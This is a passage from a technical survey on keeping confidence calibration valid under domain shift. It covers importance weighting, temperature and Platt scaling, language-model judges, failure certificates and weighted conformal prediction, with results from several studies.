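The same kind of argument appeared a decade and a half earlier, for the problem of choosing a classifier rather than a calibrator. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner with labeled source examples and unlabeled target inputs. They examine three assumptions:

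- the two input distributions are close, by a measure suited to the family of classifiers;
- some classifier in the family has a low error in both domains;
- covariate shift holds.

Earlier work had shown that the first two together are enough for successful learning. Covariate shift combined with only one of the others is not enough. In that case, for any learner and any sample sizes, some target exists on which the learner's error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

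One of their constructions places the inputs on a fine grid. The source occupies the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target occupies the even-numbered points, whose labels could be all 0 or all 1. Since no point occurs in both domains, covariate shift holds either way. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so its target error rates in the two cases add up to 1.

This construction and Afrin and Shihab's violate different assumptions of importance weighting. Afrin and Shihab let the chance of a right answer change, which can defeat a method even when overlap is perfect. Ben-David and colleagues keep covariate shift but remove overlap. They add that giving each missing point a tiny source probability would formally restore overlap without changing the result. Long prompts raise the same difficulty because the same prompt rarely occurs in both samples, so any pattern of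 right and wrong answers to them is consistent with covariate shift.

Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting can be the best or the worst choice. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their label is 1, except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The target inputs all lie above 0.9. The classifier must answer 1 below some threshold and 0 above it.

Without weights, the best threshold on the source is 0.7, so the classifier predicts 0 for the whole target. With weights, only source examples above 0.9 count, and it predicts 1 for the whole target. The unlabeled data are the same whether the target labels are 1, as covariate shift implies, or 0, but weighting cuts the error from 100% to zero in the first case and raises it from zero to 100% in the second.

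A disappointing result from reweighting does not prove that the relation between confidence and correctness has changed. Afrin and Shihab list three other explanations: too little overlap between the domains, a poor model of the weights, and errors from small samples or regularisation.

Unlabeled target data are useful under strong enough assumptions. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that the total number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But in some settings, most of those examples can be unlabeled target inputs, with no more labeled source examples than usual.

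### What a limited change allows

A weaker assumption than covariate shift is that the chance of a right answer to each input moves by at most e, so |cₜ(x) − cₛ(x)| ≤ e for every x. With overlap, exact weights and unlimited source data, the reweighted calibrator returns h(S) = Σₓ Pₜ(x | S) · cₛ(x). Its error at any score is

|Eₜ[Y | S] − h(S)| = |Σₓ Pₜ(x | S) · [cₜ(x) − cₛ(x)]| ≤ e,

because an average of numbers between −e and e also lies between −e and e. ECE is therefore at most e, and the Brier score is at most e² above that of the best calibrator based on the score. In the library example, the largest change is 20 points, for rare functions. The actual error is 15 points, because the chances for common functions stay the same. The average change over the target inputs also limits ECE, and in this example it is exactly 15 points.

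No label-free method can guarantee a smaller error under this assumption. One target could have every chance of a correct prediction e higher than in the source, and another could have every chance e lower, with all of them still between 0 and 1. The two targets look identical without labels, but their accuracies differ by 2e, so the average confidence must be at least e away from one of those accuracies. Afrin and Shihab's first construction is this case with a source accuracy of 1/2 and e = 1/4.

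The bound also guarantees that if reweighting moves a score by more than 2e, the new value is closer to the target accuracy than the old one. In the example, reweighting moves the score from 0.80 to 0.60, so improvement is guaranteed only if e is below 0.10. Here e is 0.20, but reweighting still helps because 0.60 is closer than 0.80 to the true accuracy of 0.45.

The guarantee weakens when some target inputs never occur in the source. If such inputs account for a share ρ of the target answers at some score, the error at that score can reach (1 − ρ)·e + ρ. With e = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, that is 14.5 percentage points.

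One can also assume a limit on how much the odds of a correct answer change. If the odds for each input change by at most a factor of 2 in either direction, a reweighted probability of 0.60 (odds of 1.5 to 1) corresponds to a target accuracy between 0.43 and 0.75.

Published bounds have a similar form. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives one for a classifier trained on source data without weights. The classifier's target error is at most the sum of four terms: the lowest source error of any classifier in its family, a sampling term, the average change in the labelling function, and the distance between the input distributions. An average change of 5 points in the labelling function therefore adds 5 points to the bound.

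*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) applies the idea to prediction sets like those in conformal prediction. The user supplies a function that describes how far the outcomes depart from covariate shift at each input, and setting it to zero restores the covariate shift assumption. According to the paper, data cannot confirm covariate shift without another untestable assumption. The same is true of e, which has to come from domain knowledge or from changes measured between earlier labeled domains.

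### A video probe on an outside benchmark

In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) measured a case of severe failure. They studied language models that answer questions about video. Their probe, a logistic regression on the model's hidden state, estimates the chance that the evidence needed for an answer has already appeared. The outcome is "ready" or "not ready" instead of right or wrong, but the calibration problem is the same.

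In three evaluations within its own domain, the probe's ECE was 0.104, 0.144 and 0.139. Ben-Ami and colleagues then applied a probe fitted on 3,059 video segments, 69% of them ready, unchanged to OVO-Bench, an outside benchmark with its own definition of readiness. Only 13% of the 3,913 segments there were ready. The probe still ranked them fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.83 for a probe fitted on OVO-Bench, but its ECE was 0.81. Its average score was 0.94, and it classified 99% of the segments as ready.

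The average score (0.9385) exceeds the share of ready segments (0.1306) by 0.8079. This equals the ECE, so the probe was overconfident throughout the range of scores.

Ben-Ami and colleagues give two reasons why label-free repair could not replace labels here. Label-shift estimators start from the share of segments that the probe classifies as ready, but that share was already close to 100%, so it gave almost no information about the true share. Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it cannot change which segments the probe classifies as ready.

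The first reason applies to methods that count predictions, but EM, which uses the scores, would probably have failed too. Under label shift, a fall in the share of ready segments from 69% to 13% should have lowered the average score. The average was instead 0.94, above the 0.69 expected from a probe calibrated on the source, so EM would have raised its estimate of the share. Temperature scaling could have reduced the ECE, but only to about 0.37, because even a very high temperature leaves the scores near 0.5, and only 13% of the segments were ready.

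Ben-Ami and colleagues got much better results with a small number of labels. They refitted only the offset of a Platt calibrator on eight labeled target videos. The next table shows the share of ready-or-not decisions that were correct in four settings where ready segments were rarer than in the pool used to set up the probe.

| Setting | Segments that are ready | Original threshold | Offset refitted on eight videos | Always "not ready" |
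|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 13.1% | 13.8% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Fine-grained Action | 27.3% | 57.6% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| NExT-GQA | 19.7% | 67.4% | 80.1% | 80.3% |
| ActivityNet | 18.5% | 47.2% | 81.0% | 81.5% |

Eight videos supply far more than eight labels, since OVO-Bench has about 93 scored segments per video. The repaired decisions were also no better than always answering "not ready", so the labels mainly stopped the probe from answering "ready" almost every time. In five other settings, where half of the segments were ready, refitting made the decisions slightly worse. Telling the two situations apart requires knowing the target's share of ready segments, which may not be possible without labels.

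The model's own confidence did worse than the probe. On OVO-Bench, the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.35 for readiness, so it tended to be higher when the evidence was missing. This is a milder version of the reversal in Afrin and Shihab's second construction.

### Platt scaling moved between question-answering datasets

A source calibrator can still help after such a change if the model errs in the same direction in both domains. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) fitted Platt scaling on each of three datasets, MMLU (multiple-choice questions), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA, and applied each fit to all three. They tested five open models and three kinds of confidence score. The most effective score was the share of 20 sampled answers that had the same meaning as the most common one.

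After calibration, a language model rewrote each answer with hedging phrases to match the answer's new probability. Three other models rated how confident the text sounded, and the ECE is based on those ratings, so the results reflect the rewriting as well as the calibrator. The table shows average ECE before and after the procedure, calculated from the paper's absolute and percentage reductions.

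| Calibrator fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.206 → 0.104 | 0.316 → 0.219 | 0.369 → 0.245 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.179 → 0.125 | 0.316 → 0.131 | 0.369 → 0.186 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.331 → 0.125 | 0.316 → 0.136 | 0.369 → 0.203 |

Average ECE fell in every transfer, including those using the other two confidence scores. On TruthfulQA, the calibrator fitted on SQuAD 2.0 did better than the one fitted on TruthfulQA itself. The paper reports a similar advantage on MMLU, where the TruthfulQA calibrator reduced ECE by 62% and MMLU's own calibrator reduced it by 50%. But the two runs started with different ECEs, and the final ECE was lower with MMLU's own calibrator.

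Yeh and colleagues attribute the successful transfers to confidence being wrong in the same direction on each dataset. With the agreement score, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 18 points on MMLU and 33 points on each of the other two datasets. A calibrator that had learned to lower confidence on one dataset therefore also helped on the others. Transfers between datasets with similar overconfidence came closest to matching a calibrator fitted on the target.

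Even when a model is miscalibrated in the same direction on the source and the target, a correction learned on the source can overshoot. Subtracting the source's average overconfidence would bring the target's average confidence closer to accuracy only if the source's overconfidence was less than twice the target's. Subtracting 33 points on MMLU would turn 18 points of overconfidence into 15 points of underconfidence, a slightly smaller error. On a dataset where the model was overconfident by 10 points, the same subtraction would leave it underconfident by 23.

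## Tests on language models acting as judges

Yeh and colleagues applied a source calibrator to new datasets unchanged. In September 2026, Afrin and Shihab tested whether unlabeled target data could improve on this approach. They compared importance weighting, the label-shift correction and several simpler calibrators on the same transfers, using confidence scores from *judges* (language models that grade other models' answers).

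### Judges, questions and splits

The questions came from eight domains with 40 items each: arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), reading comprehension (SQuAD), two sets of yes/no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA), dialogue summaries (SAMSum), short programs (HumanEval) and questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA). A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters answered all 320, and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters answered them as a replication.

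Eight open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters judged both sets of answers. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and one frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged only the first set. Each transfer applies a calibrator fitted for one judge on one domain to another domain, so with eight domains there are 8 × 7 = 56 transfers per judge for each set of answers. The total is 1,176 transfers, with 896 from the eight models that judged both sets and 280 from the other five.

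Each judge read the question, a reference answer and the candidate answer, then replied with a single number between 0 and 1. It could use at most eight tokens, so it could not reason first. A reply without a number counted as 0.5. One judge gave no number on 21% of items, and the overall rate of such replies ranged from 2% to 11% across differently worded prompts with the same meaning.

Afrin and Shihab split each domain into sets of 24 and 16 items. They fitted the calibrator on the source domain's 24 items, used the target domain's 16 for adaptation, and tested on the target's 24. The weighting and label-shift methods used the 16 adaptation items without labels, while the target calibrators also used the labels.

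The labels are less reliable for two domains, summaries and TruthfulQA, where the grade depended on word overlap with a reference and a 1.5-billion-parameter model graded the borderline cases. That model produced 65% of the summary labels, and a pure overlap rule agreed with the final labels on only 32.5% of summaries.

### Controls with a known shift

To check their methods, Afrin and Shihab built datasets in which they set the shift themselves. For each of the 12 open judges, they took real scores, assigned outcomes by a known rule, and drew 200 source and 2,000 target examples. They repeated this 30 times. The table gives the mean target Brier score. The correction is importance weighting in every row except the label shift row, where it adjusts for the new shares of right and wrong answers.

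| Shift | Plain Platt scaling | Estimated correction | Exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, designed so that weights matter | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real tasks | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

In the designed covariate shift, answers scored below the judge's median are right 75% of the time, and those scored above it only 25%. High scores are common in the source and low scores in the target. Platt scaling with a slope of zero or more cannot fit an accuracy that falls as the score rises, so its best fit gives nearly the same confidence to every answer. Without weights, that confidence is near the low source accuracy. Weighting moves it towards the higher target accuracy, and the estimated weights worked as well as the exact ones.

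This control shows that the weighted fit works, but the weights are easy to estimate here because the shift depends only on the score. The possible gain is also limited. Returning 0.5 for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.250, slightly better than the weighted fit, while using the true accuracies of 75% and 25% as confidences would give 0.188.

Platt scaling could already fit the accuracies well under the mild covariate shift, so there was little to correct. In the conditional shift, both domains had the same scores, but an answer with probability p of being right in the source domain had probability 1 − p in the target. The exact weights were therefore all equal, so weighting could not help, as the impossibility proof implies.

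### Why weighting changed nothing on real tasks

In the 448 main transfers, which used the eight smaller judges and the first set of answers, weighted and plain Platt scaling both had a mean Brier score of 0.362. The domain classifier, a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in each question, separated source from target questions almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0. Yet the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which means the weights typically differed from their average by only about 6%.

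When source and target questions are completely separated, the weights can be nearly equal, as in the earlier example of a perfect domain classifier, because no source question resembles the target much more than the rest. The weighted fit is then almost the same as the unweighted one. Afrin and Shihab therefore attribute the failure to missing overlap in these features rather than to a change in the chance of a right answer. They make no claim about other features.

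Effective sample size can be high even when overlap is poor. *Beyond IPS* (2026), a study of advertising systems, treats a value close to n as a sign of good overlap, but warns that this depends on the features and on the classifier's probabilities. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026), poor overlap produced a low value instead. Classifiers using text embeddings separated two collections of emails with an AUROC near 0.98, and one of the classifiers left an effective sample size of only 297 out of 15,223.

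*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) gives a larger example of weights that look reliable but produce poor estimates. The study used logged answers from one language-model system to estimate the quality of others, on 4,961 prompts. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1% of the data to above 80%, but the weighted estimates still put pairs of systems in the right order only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing. For systems that differed meaningfully from the original, only 19 to 49% of the logged answers fell in the region that held 90% of the new system's answers, and stabilising the weights could not make up for the missing answers. Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated judge gave the right order 94% of the time.

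Missing overlap could plausibly explain the judge study's result too, since programming tasks and dialogue summaries share little vocabulary. But the AUROC of 1.0 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Afrin and Shihab did not compute the weights on held-out questions and trained the classifier on only 40 texts, which together contained far more than 40 distinct words and word pairs. Such a classifier could probably separate two random halves of a single domain when tested on the texts it was trained on. Regularisation on so few texts also keeps the outputs close together, so the weights could have been nearly equal even if some source questions had resembled the target.

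### What a fairer test of weighting would need

A fairer test would start with domains that overlap. For example, the source could contain 80% arithmetic problems and 20% yes/no questions, and the target the reverse. The chance of a right answer to each question would stay the same, so covariate shift would hold, and the exact weights would be 1/4 for arithmetic problems and 4 for yes/no questions. The researchers could then reduce the overlap in steps and see when the estimated weights stop helping.

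It would also need more graded answers. With weights of 1/4 and 4, the effective sample size is about 31% of the actual one, so the 24 fitting items in the judge study would count as about seven, and 400 items would count as about 123. Larger judge studies are feasible. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tested judges with up to 70 billion parameters on two outside benchmarks, one of 620 examples and one of about 3,000.

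The features used to estimate the weights matter as much as the sample size. Afrin and Shihab used only the question, not the candidate answer or the reference. A fairer test would include all three texts and the judge's score, compare several representations, and compute each weight with a classifier not trained on that example. It would also set aside enough target labels to check whether similar inputs have the same chance of a right answer in both domains.

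*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* takes a related approach, converting each input into a structured summary of what explains the judge's errors. It argues that weighting on the full text fails because the text contains too much irrelevant information. The method produces an interval for the judge's score rather than a recalibrated probability. Across changes of model, answering system and topic, its intervals contained the true value at a rate closer to the intended one than the comparison methods' intervals did.

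### Pooled, predicted and target temperatures

The simplest calibrators did better than weighting on the main transfers. The table gives the mean change in target Brier score from the raw score of 0.414. The *harm rate* is the share of transfers in which the calibrator made the target Brier score worse. The last two columns come from the replication with Llama's answers.

| Method | Labels used for fitting | Change in Brier | Resulting Brier | Harm rate | Change, replication | Harm rate, replication |
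|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source temperature | 24 source | −0.147 | 0.267 | 0.13 | −0.143 | 0.08 |
| Pooled temperature | 168 from seven domains | −0.163 | 0.251 | 0.17 | −0.152 | 0.09 |
| Source Platt | 24 source | −0.052 | 0.362 | 0.34 | −0.058 | 0.24 |
| Weighted Platt | 24 source | −0.052 | 0.362 | 0.34 | −0.067 | 0.23 |
| Label-shift correction | 24 source | +0.023 | 0.437 | 0.49 | +0.043 | 0.59 |
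| Target temperature | 16 target | −0.171 | 0.243 | 0.09 | −0.155 | 0.05 |
| Target Platt | 16 target | −0.136 | 0.278 | 0.12 | −0.102 | 0.11 |

A *pooled temperature* is a single temperature fitted to graded answers from every domain except the target. Afrin and Shihab call this multi-domain temperature scaling, a name introduced for a different method in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022). That method fits a separate temperature for each graded domain, then trains a linear regression to predict the temperature from an input's features, so each new input gets its own *predicted temperature* without a label. On microscope images of cells from 14 unseen experiments, one network had an average ECE of 26.2% with raw scores, 13.8% with a pooled temperature and 5.3% with predicted temperatures. This approach assumes that the relation between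 features and the best temperature also holds in the new domain, which is more plausible when the graded domains are varied.

Temperature scaling beat Platt scaling in the judge study even though it has fewer parameters. Platt scaling's offset is fitted to the source accuracy, which can be far from the target accuracy. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope fell to almost zero, so the calibrator returned roughly the source accuracy for every answer. If that accuracy is 90% and the target accuracy is 20%, the Brier score is 0.65. Temperature scaling can only move scores towards or away from 0.5, which limits the damage when the fitted temperature is too high.

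This also explains most of the improvement. Returning 0.5 for every answer would lower the mean Brier score by 0.164. The source temperature lowered it by less, the pooled temperature by about the same amount, and the temperature fitted on target labels by only 0.007 more. The raw scores were so overconfident, and ranked answers so poorly, that moving them towards 0.5 was almost the best a temperature could do. The main transfers are therefore weak evidence that a fitted temperature carries useful information from one domain to another.

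Target labels were more clearly useful for the stronger judges. The four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a mean raw Brier score of 0.299. Source Platt scaling raised it by 0.018 and did harm in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 target labels lowered it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a raw score of 0.232, better than returning 0.5 every time. Source Platt scaling raised that score by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 target labels lowered it by 0.052 and did no harm in any transfer. Afrin and Shihab call the trend suggestive because they tested only one frontier judge.

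The differences between temperature methods are uncertain. The 95% interval for the change in Brier score runs from −0.231 to −0.081 for the source temperature and from −0.254 to −0.097 for the target temperature. The 448 transfers reuse 64 combinations of judge and target domain, so they provide much less evidence than 448 independent transfers would. However, the target temperature was best or tied for best in each of ten splits of the questions.

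Predicted temperatures have also worked on language models, in a test with many more domains. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, train a small network to predict a temperature from the language model's internal features. For a new task, they average the predictions over all its unlabeled prompts to get one temperature. They tested this on each of the 57 subjects of MMLU after training on the other 56. With Llama 2 Chat 7B, the average ECE was 0.260 for raw scores, 0.119 with a pooled temperature, 0.078 with the predicted one and 0.062 with one fitted on all the target labels. Predicting the temperature worked better than fitting it on fewer than about 30 target labels.

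The subjects of MMLU share a format, which probably made the prediction easier. On 23 BIG-bench tasks, which are more varied, the predicted temperature did not beat the pooled one by more than the margin of error. On free-text questions, Shen and colleagues asked the model whether its own answer was correct and calibrated that reply. The ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.071 with a pooled temperature, 0.065 with the predicted one, and 0.029 with target labels.

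*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) extends the idea to new models as well as new tasks. It checks whether the training tasks cover the new ones by comparing their average confidence and accuracy. This check is informative for research, but it can't be done without target labels, which are needed to calculate accuracy.

### The accuracy gap and the failure certificate

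A team with a few target labels might compare accuracy in the two domains and distrust the calibrator if the difference is large. Afrin and Shihab prove what this *accuracy gap* implies. Let πₛ and πₜ be the source and target accuracy, and μₛ and μₜ the calibrator's average output in each domain. Since target calibration error is never smaller than |πₜ − μₜ|, it follows that

target calibration error ≥ |πₜ − πₛ| − |μₜ − μₛ| − |πₛ − μₛ|.

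Suppose accuracy and average confidence are both 0.80 on the source, but 0.50 and 0.70 respectively on the target. Accuracy fell by 0.30 and confidence by only 0.10, so the calibration error is at least 0.20. If confidence had also fallen to 0.50, the bound would be zero. A large accuracy gap therefore need not cause calibration error if the calibrator lowers confidence by the same amount. Calibration errors can also be large when the accuracy gap is zero, because they can cancel out in the average.

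In the experiments, the gap poorly predicted whether Platt scaling would help. Its correlation with the change in Brier score was 0.25 in the main transfers (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) and 0.09 in the replication. Reusing the test labels to calculate the gap would have overstated the relation, raising the correlation in the main transfers to 0.44. For both sets of answers, the raw Brier score on the 16 labeled target items was a better predictor of the calibrated Brier score.

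The *failure certificate* turns the bound into a test. It estimates the accuracies and average outputs from labeled samples and subtracts a margin for sampling error. With n labels per domain, K calibrators and a permitted error probability δ, the margin for each average is

ε = √(ln(4(K + 1)/δ) / (2n)),

and the certificate subtracts it six times, four times for the source and twice for the target. If the result is above a chosen tolerance, the calibration error is too large, with probability at least 1 − δ. A result below the tolerance does not mean that the calibrator is safe.

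For six calibrators and δ = 0.05, 16 labels per domain give a margin of 0.44. The six margins add up to 2.67, but an accuracy gap cannot exceed 1, so the certificate could not reject any calibrator. With 1,024 labels per domain, the margins add up to 0.33. To certify an error above 0.10, the estimated bound must therefore exceed 0.43 before the margins are subtracted, and few calibrators are that bad. In simulations built from the judges' real scores, the certificate detected only 13% of the calibrators whose error exceeded 0.10. Its bounds held in every simulation, although the guarantee required them to hold only 95% of the time, which confirms that the margins are wider than necessary.

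Much of this caution comes from estimating |πₜ − μₜ| indirectly, through the source. With target labels, one can estimate it directly. The same kind of inequality then gives a total margin of about 0.10 for six calibrators and 1,024 target labels, instead of 0.33. Landesberg and Narayan use this direct comparison in their audit. They calibrated judge scores on graded answers from one system, then used small graded samples from other systems to test whether the average error was zero. The calibrator passed for three of them and failed for one designed to be unhelpful, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31. Like the certificate, this audit can miss errors that cancel out.

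Afrin and Shihab recommend using 16 target labels to fit a temperature rather than to calculate the certificate. Using the labels this way can help repair a failure that even a better test would only detect.

### Evidence from other transfers

The direction of a transfer can matter as much as the distance between the domains. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, applied calibrators fitted on GSM8K to GSMHard, which has similar problems with larger numbers, and did the same in reverse, without refitting. The confidence score was the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. The table shows ECE on the target dataset, calculated from the raw values and changes reported in the paper.

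| Model | Calibrator fitted on | Tested on | Raw | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSMHard | GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSMHard | GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |

Llama answers 82% of GSM8K correctly but only 35% of GSMHard, and its confidence is close to 100% on both. A calibrator fitted on GSM8K improves calibration on GSMHard but doesn't lower confidence enough, while one fitted on GSMHard lowers it far too much on GSM8K. These datasets would also be a hard test for weighting because their wording is almost the same. Features that ignore the size of the numbers would show good overlap between the datasets but wouldn't capture why accuracy falls.

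Moving a calibrator between models can do more damage. When Ma and colleagues applied Qwen's GSM8K temperature of 3.9 to Llama on the same dataset, Llama's ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.824. Llama's accuracy was also 0.824, which suggests that its confidence had fallen to almost zero. The temperature scales the logits of every token in the vocabulary, so too high a value spreads probability over tens of thousands of tokens.

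A similar failure occurs in forecasting. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) applied standard calibrators to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction platform they were not fitted on, and they made ECE worse. A calibrator built from a small language model still improved it. In contrast, *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) calibrated a method for choosing the next token on general instruction data and got benchmark results close to those from calibrating on target-domain data. This suggests that the relation between a token's probability and its correctness is fairly stable across domains, but the test measured answer quality, not calibration.

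Calibrators fitted on agreement between sampled answers also depend on a stable relation between the score and agreement. Zollo and colleagues fitted a calibrator on mathematics problems in one language and tested it in others. Its average ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. A variant that recalibrated token probabilities to predict agreement did worse than the raw probabilities when it was fitted on one mathematics dataset and tested on another.

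All these methods can use only the information in the score. On hard biomedical questions, *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found AUROCs near 0.5, so no recalibration of the score could help a user decide which answers to trust.

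## Using the weights to decide when to answer

Many systems use confidence only to make a decision, such as whether to answer or abstain, or whether to return one answer or several. These systems need a confidence threshold with a known error rate, not a calibrated probability for each answer. They can set this threshold directly from graded answers in the source domain and use importance weights to adjust it for a new domain.

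### Conformal prediction and its weighted form

Conformal prediction sets a threshold for returning sets of answers. On a multiple-choice question, each option can have a *nonconformity score* of 1 minus the probability the model gives it, so unlikely options have high scores. The following steps give sets that contain the right option with probability at least 1 − α:

1. Compute the nonconformity score of the right option for each of n graded questions.
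2. Sort these scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new question, return every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new question comes from the same distribution as the graded ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. That score is therefore at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds for any model, but less accurate models need larger sets.

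Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, replace the equal counts with importance weights. For a new question x, the score of source question i gets the share

pᵢ(x) = w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)).

The new question's share, w(x) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)), goes to a score of infinity because its true score is unknown. The threshold is the smallest score at which the cumulative share reaches 1 − α. Under covariate shift, this restores the guarantee on the target if the weights are exact up to a constant factor, which cancels in the shares.

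Suppose there are 40 graded source questions, 30 easy and 10 hard, and the goal is 80% coverage. As in the earlier example, easy questions have a weight of 1/3 and hard ones a weight of 3. The new question is hard.

| Score of the right option | Easy questions | Hard questions | Accumulated share, unweighted | Accumulated share, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 54% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 9 | 3 | 83% | 57% |
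| 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 95% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 98% | 93% |

Without weights, the threshold is 0.3, so the set contains only options with a probability of at least 0.7. With weights, the threshold rises to 0.6, so the set contains options with a probability of at least 0.4. If the frequencies in the table hold in the target domain, where three quarters of the questions are hard, the set would include the right option only 62% of the time with the old threshold and 92.5% of the time with the new one. The second figure is higher than necessary because the scores take only four values.

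The last 7% of the weighted share is at infinity. As *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains, the threshold becomes infinite when the source questions' combined share is below 1 − α. Here that happens for any new question with a weight above 10, and the method then returns every option. This result is valid but useless, and it shows that the source contains too little information about questions of that kind.

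Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, using intervals around a predicted sound level instead of sets of options. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data with known weights. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 82.2% of the shifted test points on average, while intervals computed with the exact weights covered 90.8%. The weighted intervals' coverage varied more between splits than coverage did without a shift, because weighting lowers the effective sample size.

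*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that this guarantee requires covariate shift and a ratio that is known or well approximated. Estimated weights can also leave the threshold almost unchanged. In Afrin and Shihab's transfers between real tasks, for example, the weights were almost equal, so a weighted threshold would have been close to the unweighted one.

### A shared threshold for language-model prompts

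Lin and colleagues adapt the weighted method to language models in three steps:

1. Estimate the weights with a domain classifier, as described earlier, from embeddings of the source prompts and a batch of ungraded target prompts.
2. Put a fixed weight λ at infinity in place of the new question's own weight. By default, λ is the largest weight of any source question.
3. Find the weighted threshold from the source scores and use it for every question in the batch.

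The second step is the main change. With embeddings, a target question can have a far greater weight than any source question, in which case the original method would return every option. A fixed λ avoids this and removes the need to compute a new threshold for each question.

The regularising weight makes the prediction sets larger. Lin and colleagues prove that with the default λ, the share of the total weight placed at infinity lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1), where n_eff is the effective sample size. In the example of 40 questions, λ is 3 and its share is 7%, so the threshold has to cover 86% of the source weight to reach 80% of the total. With 40 equal weights, 82% would be enough. The bounds imply that for a 90% target, the method always returns every option if n_eff is below 9, and always has a finite threshold if n_eff is at least 81.

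It also weakens the guarantee. Coverage is now at least 1 − α minus a term that grows with the difference between source and target scores, and computing that term would require target labels. Lin and colleagues show that the term is small if questions with nearby embeddings have similar score distributions. An easy and a hard question on the same subject can violate this condition. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) finds a similar limit for weighted methods that control error rates, and concludes that a labeled audit is needed to find problems that unlabeled checks cannot detect.

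Lin and colleagues tested the method on MMLU questions from 17 subjects, each question with six answer options. They set the threshold on one subject and applied it to another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open models, with a target coverage of 90%. With ordinary conformal prediction, coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs for every model, and median coverage was also below 90% for several models. The weighted method raised median coverage for every model and left fewer pairs with low coverage, though its prediction sets were modestly larger.

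The largest gains came on the pairs where ordinary coverage was lowest, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that the method adapts to the shift. But any higher threshold would probably produce some of this pattern, because a pair at 70% coverage has more room to improve than one at 95%. Comparing the method with ordinary sets of the same average size would separate the two effects.

They also varied λ from zero to five times its default. Smaller values gave smaller sets but risked low coverage under large shifts. Above the default, coverage improved little while the sets grew quickly.

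### Unknown mixtures of familiar questions

A batch of target prompts is not always available, and the mix of questions can change between batches. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the target contains the same subpopulations as the source but in unknown proportions.

If the source examples have subpopulation labels, a classifier can estimate which subpopulation a new input belongs to and weight the source examples to match. Wang and colleagues tested this on images from 26 groups, using 100 random mixtures and a 90% coverage target. With one image classifier, the ordinary method's coverage averaged 90.5%, but its standard deviation across mixtures was 2.6 percentage points. Coverage can therefore be too low on some mixtures even when the average is close to the target. The weighted method averaged 91.0%, with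 a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

For source examples without such labels, they use similarity. The method embeds the new question, keeps a fixed fraction of the source questions, choosing the most similar, and weights the closer ones more heavily. It then computes a weighted threshold for that question alone. A parameter σ controls how quickly the weights fall as similarity decreases. A large σ makes the weights nearly equal, while a small one reduces variation between mixtures but can move average coverage away from the target. In some of the image tests, Wang and colleagues tuned σ separately for each coverage level, which would be difficult without target labels.

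Their language test used this version to detect hallucinations, meaning false answers. LLaMA-3-8B answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and mathematics problems from GSM8K, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The source sample had 819 questions from each dataset, and the test sets mixed the two datasets in 100 random proportions. The detector was meant to reach a chosen *recall*, the share of false answers that it flags, so they calculated the threshold from only the false answers in the source sample.

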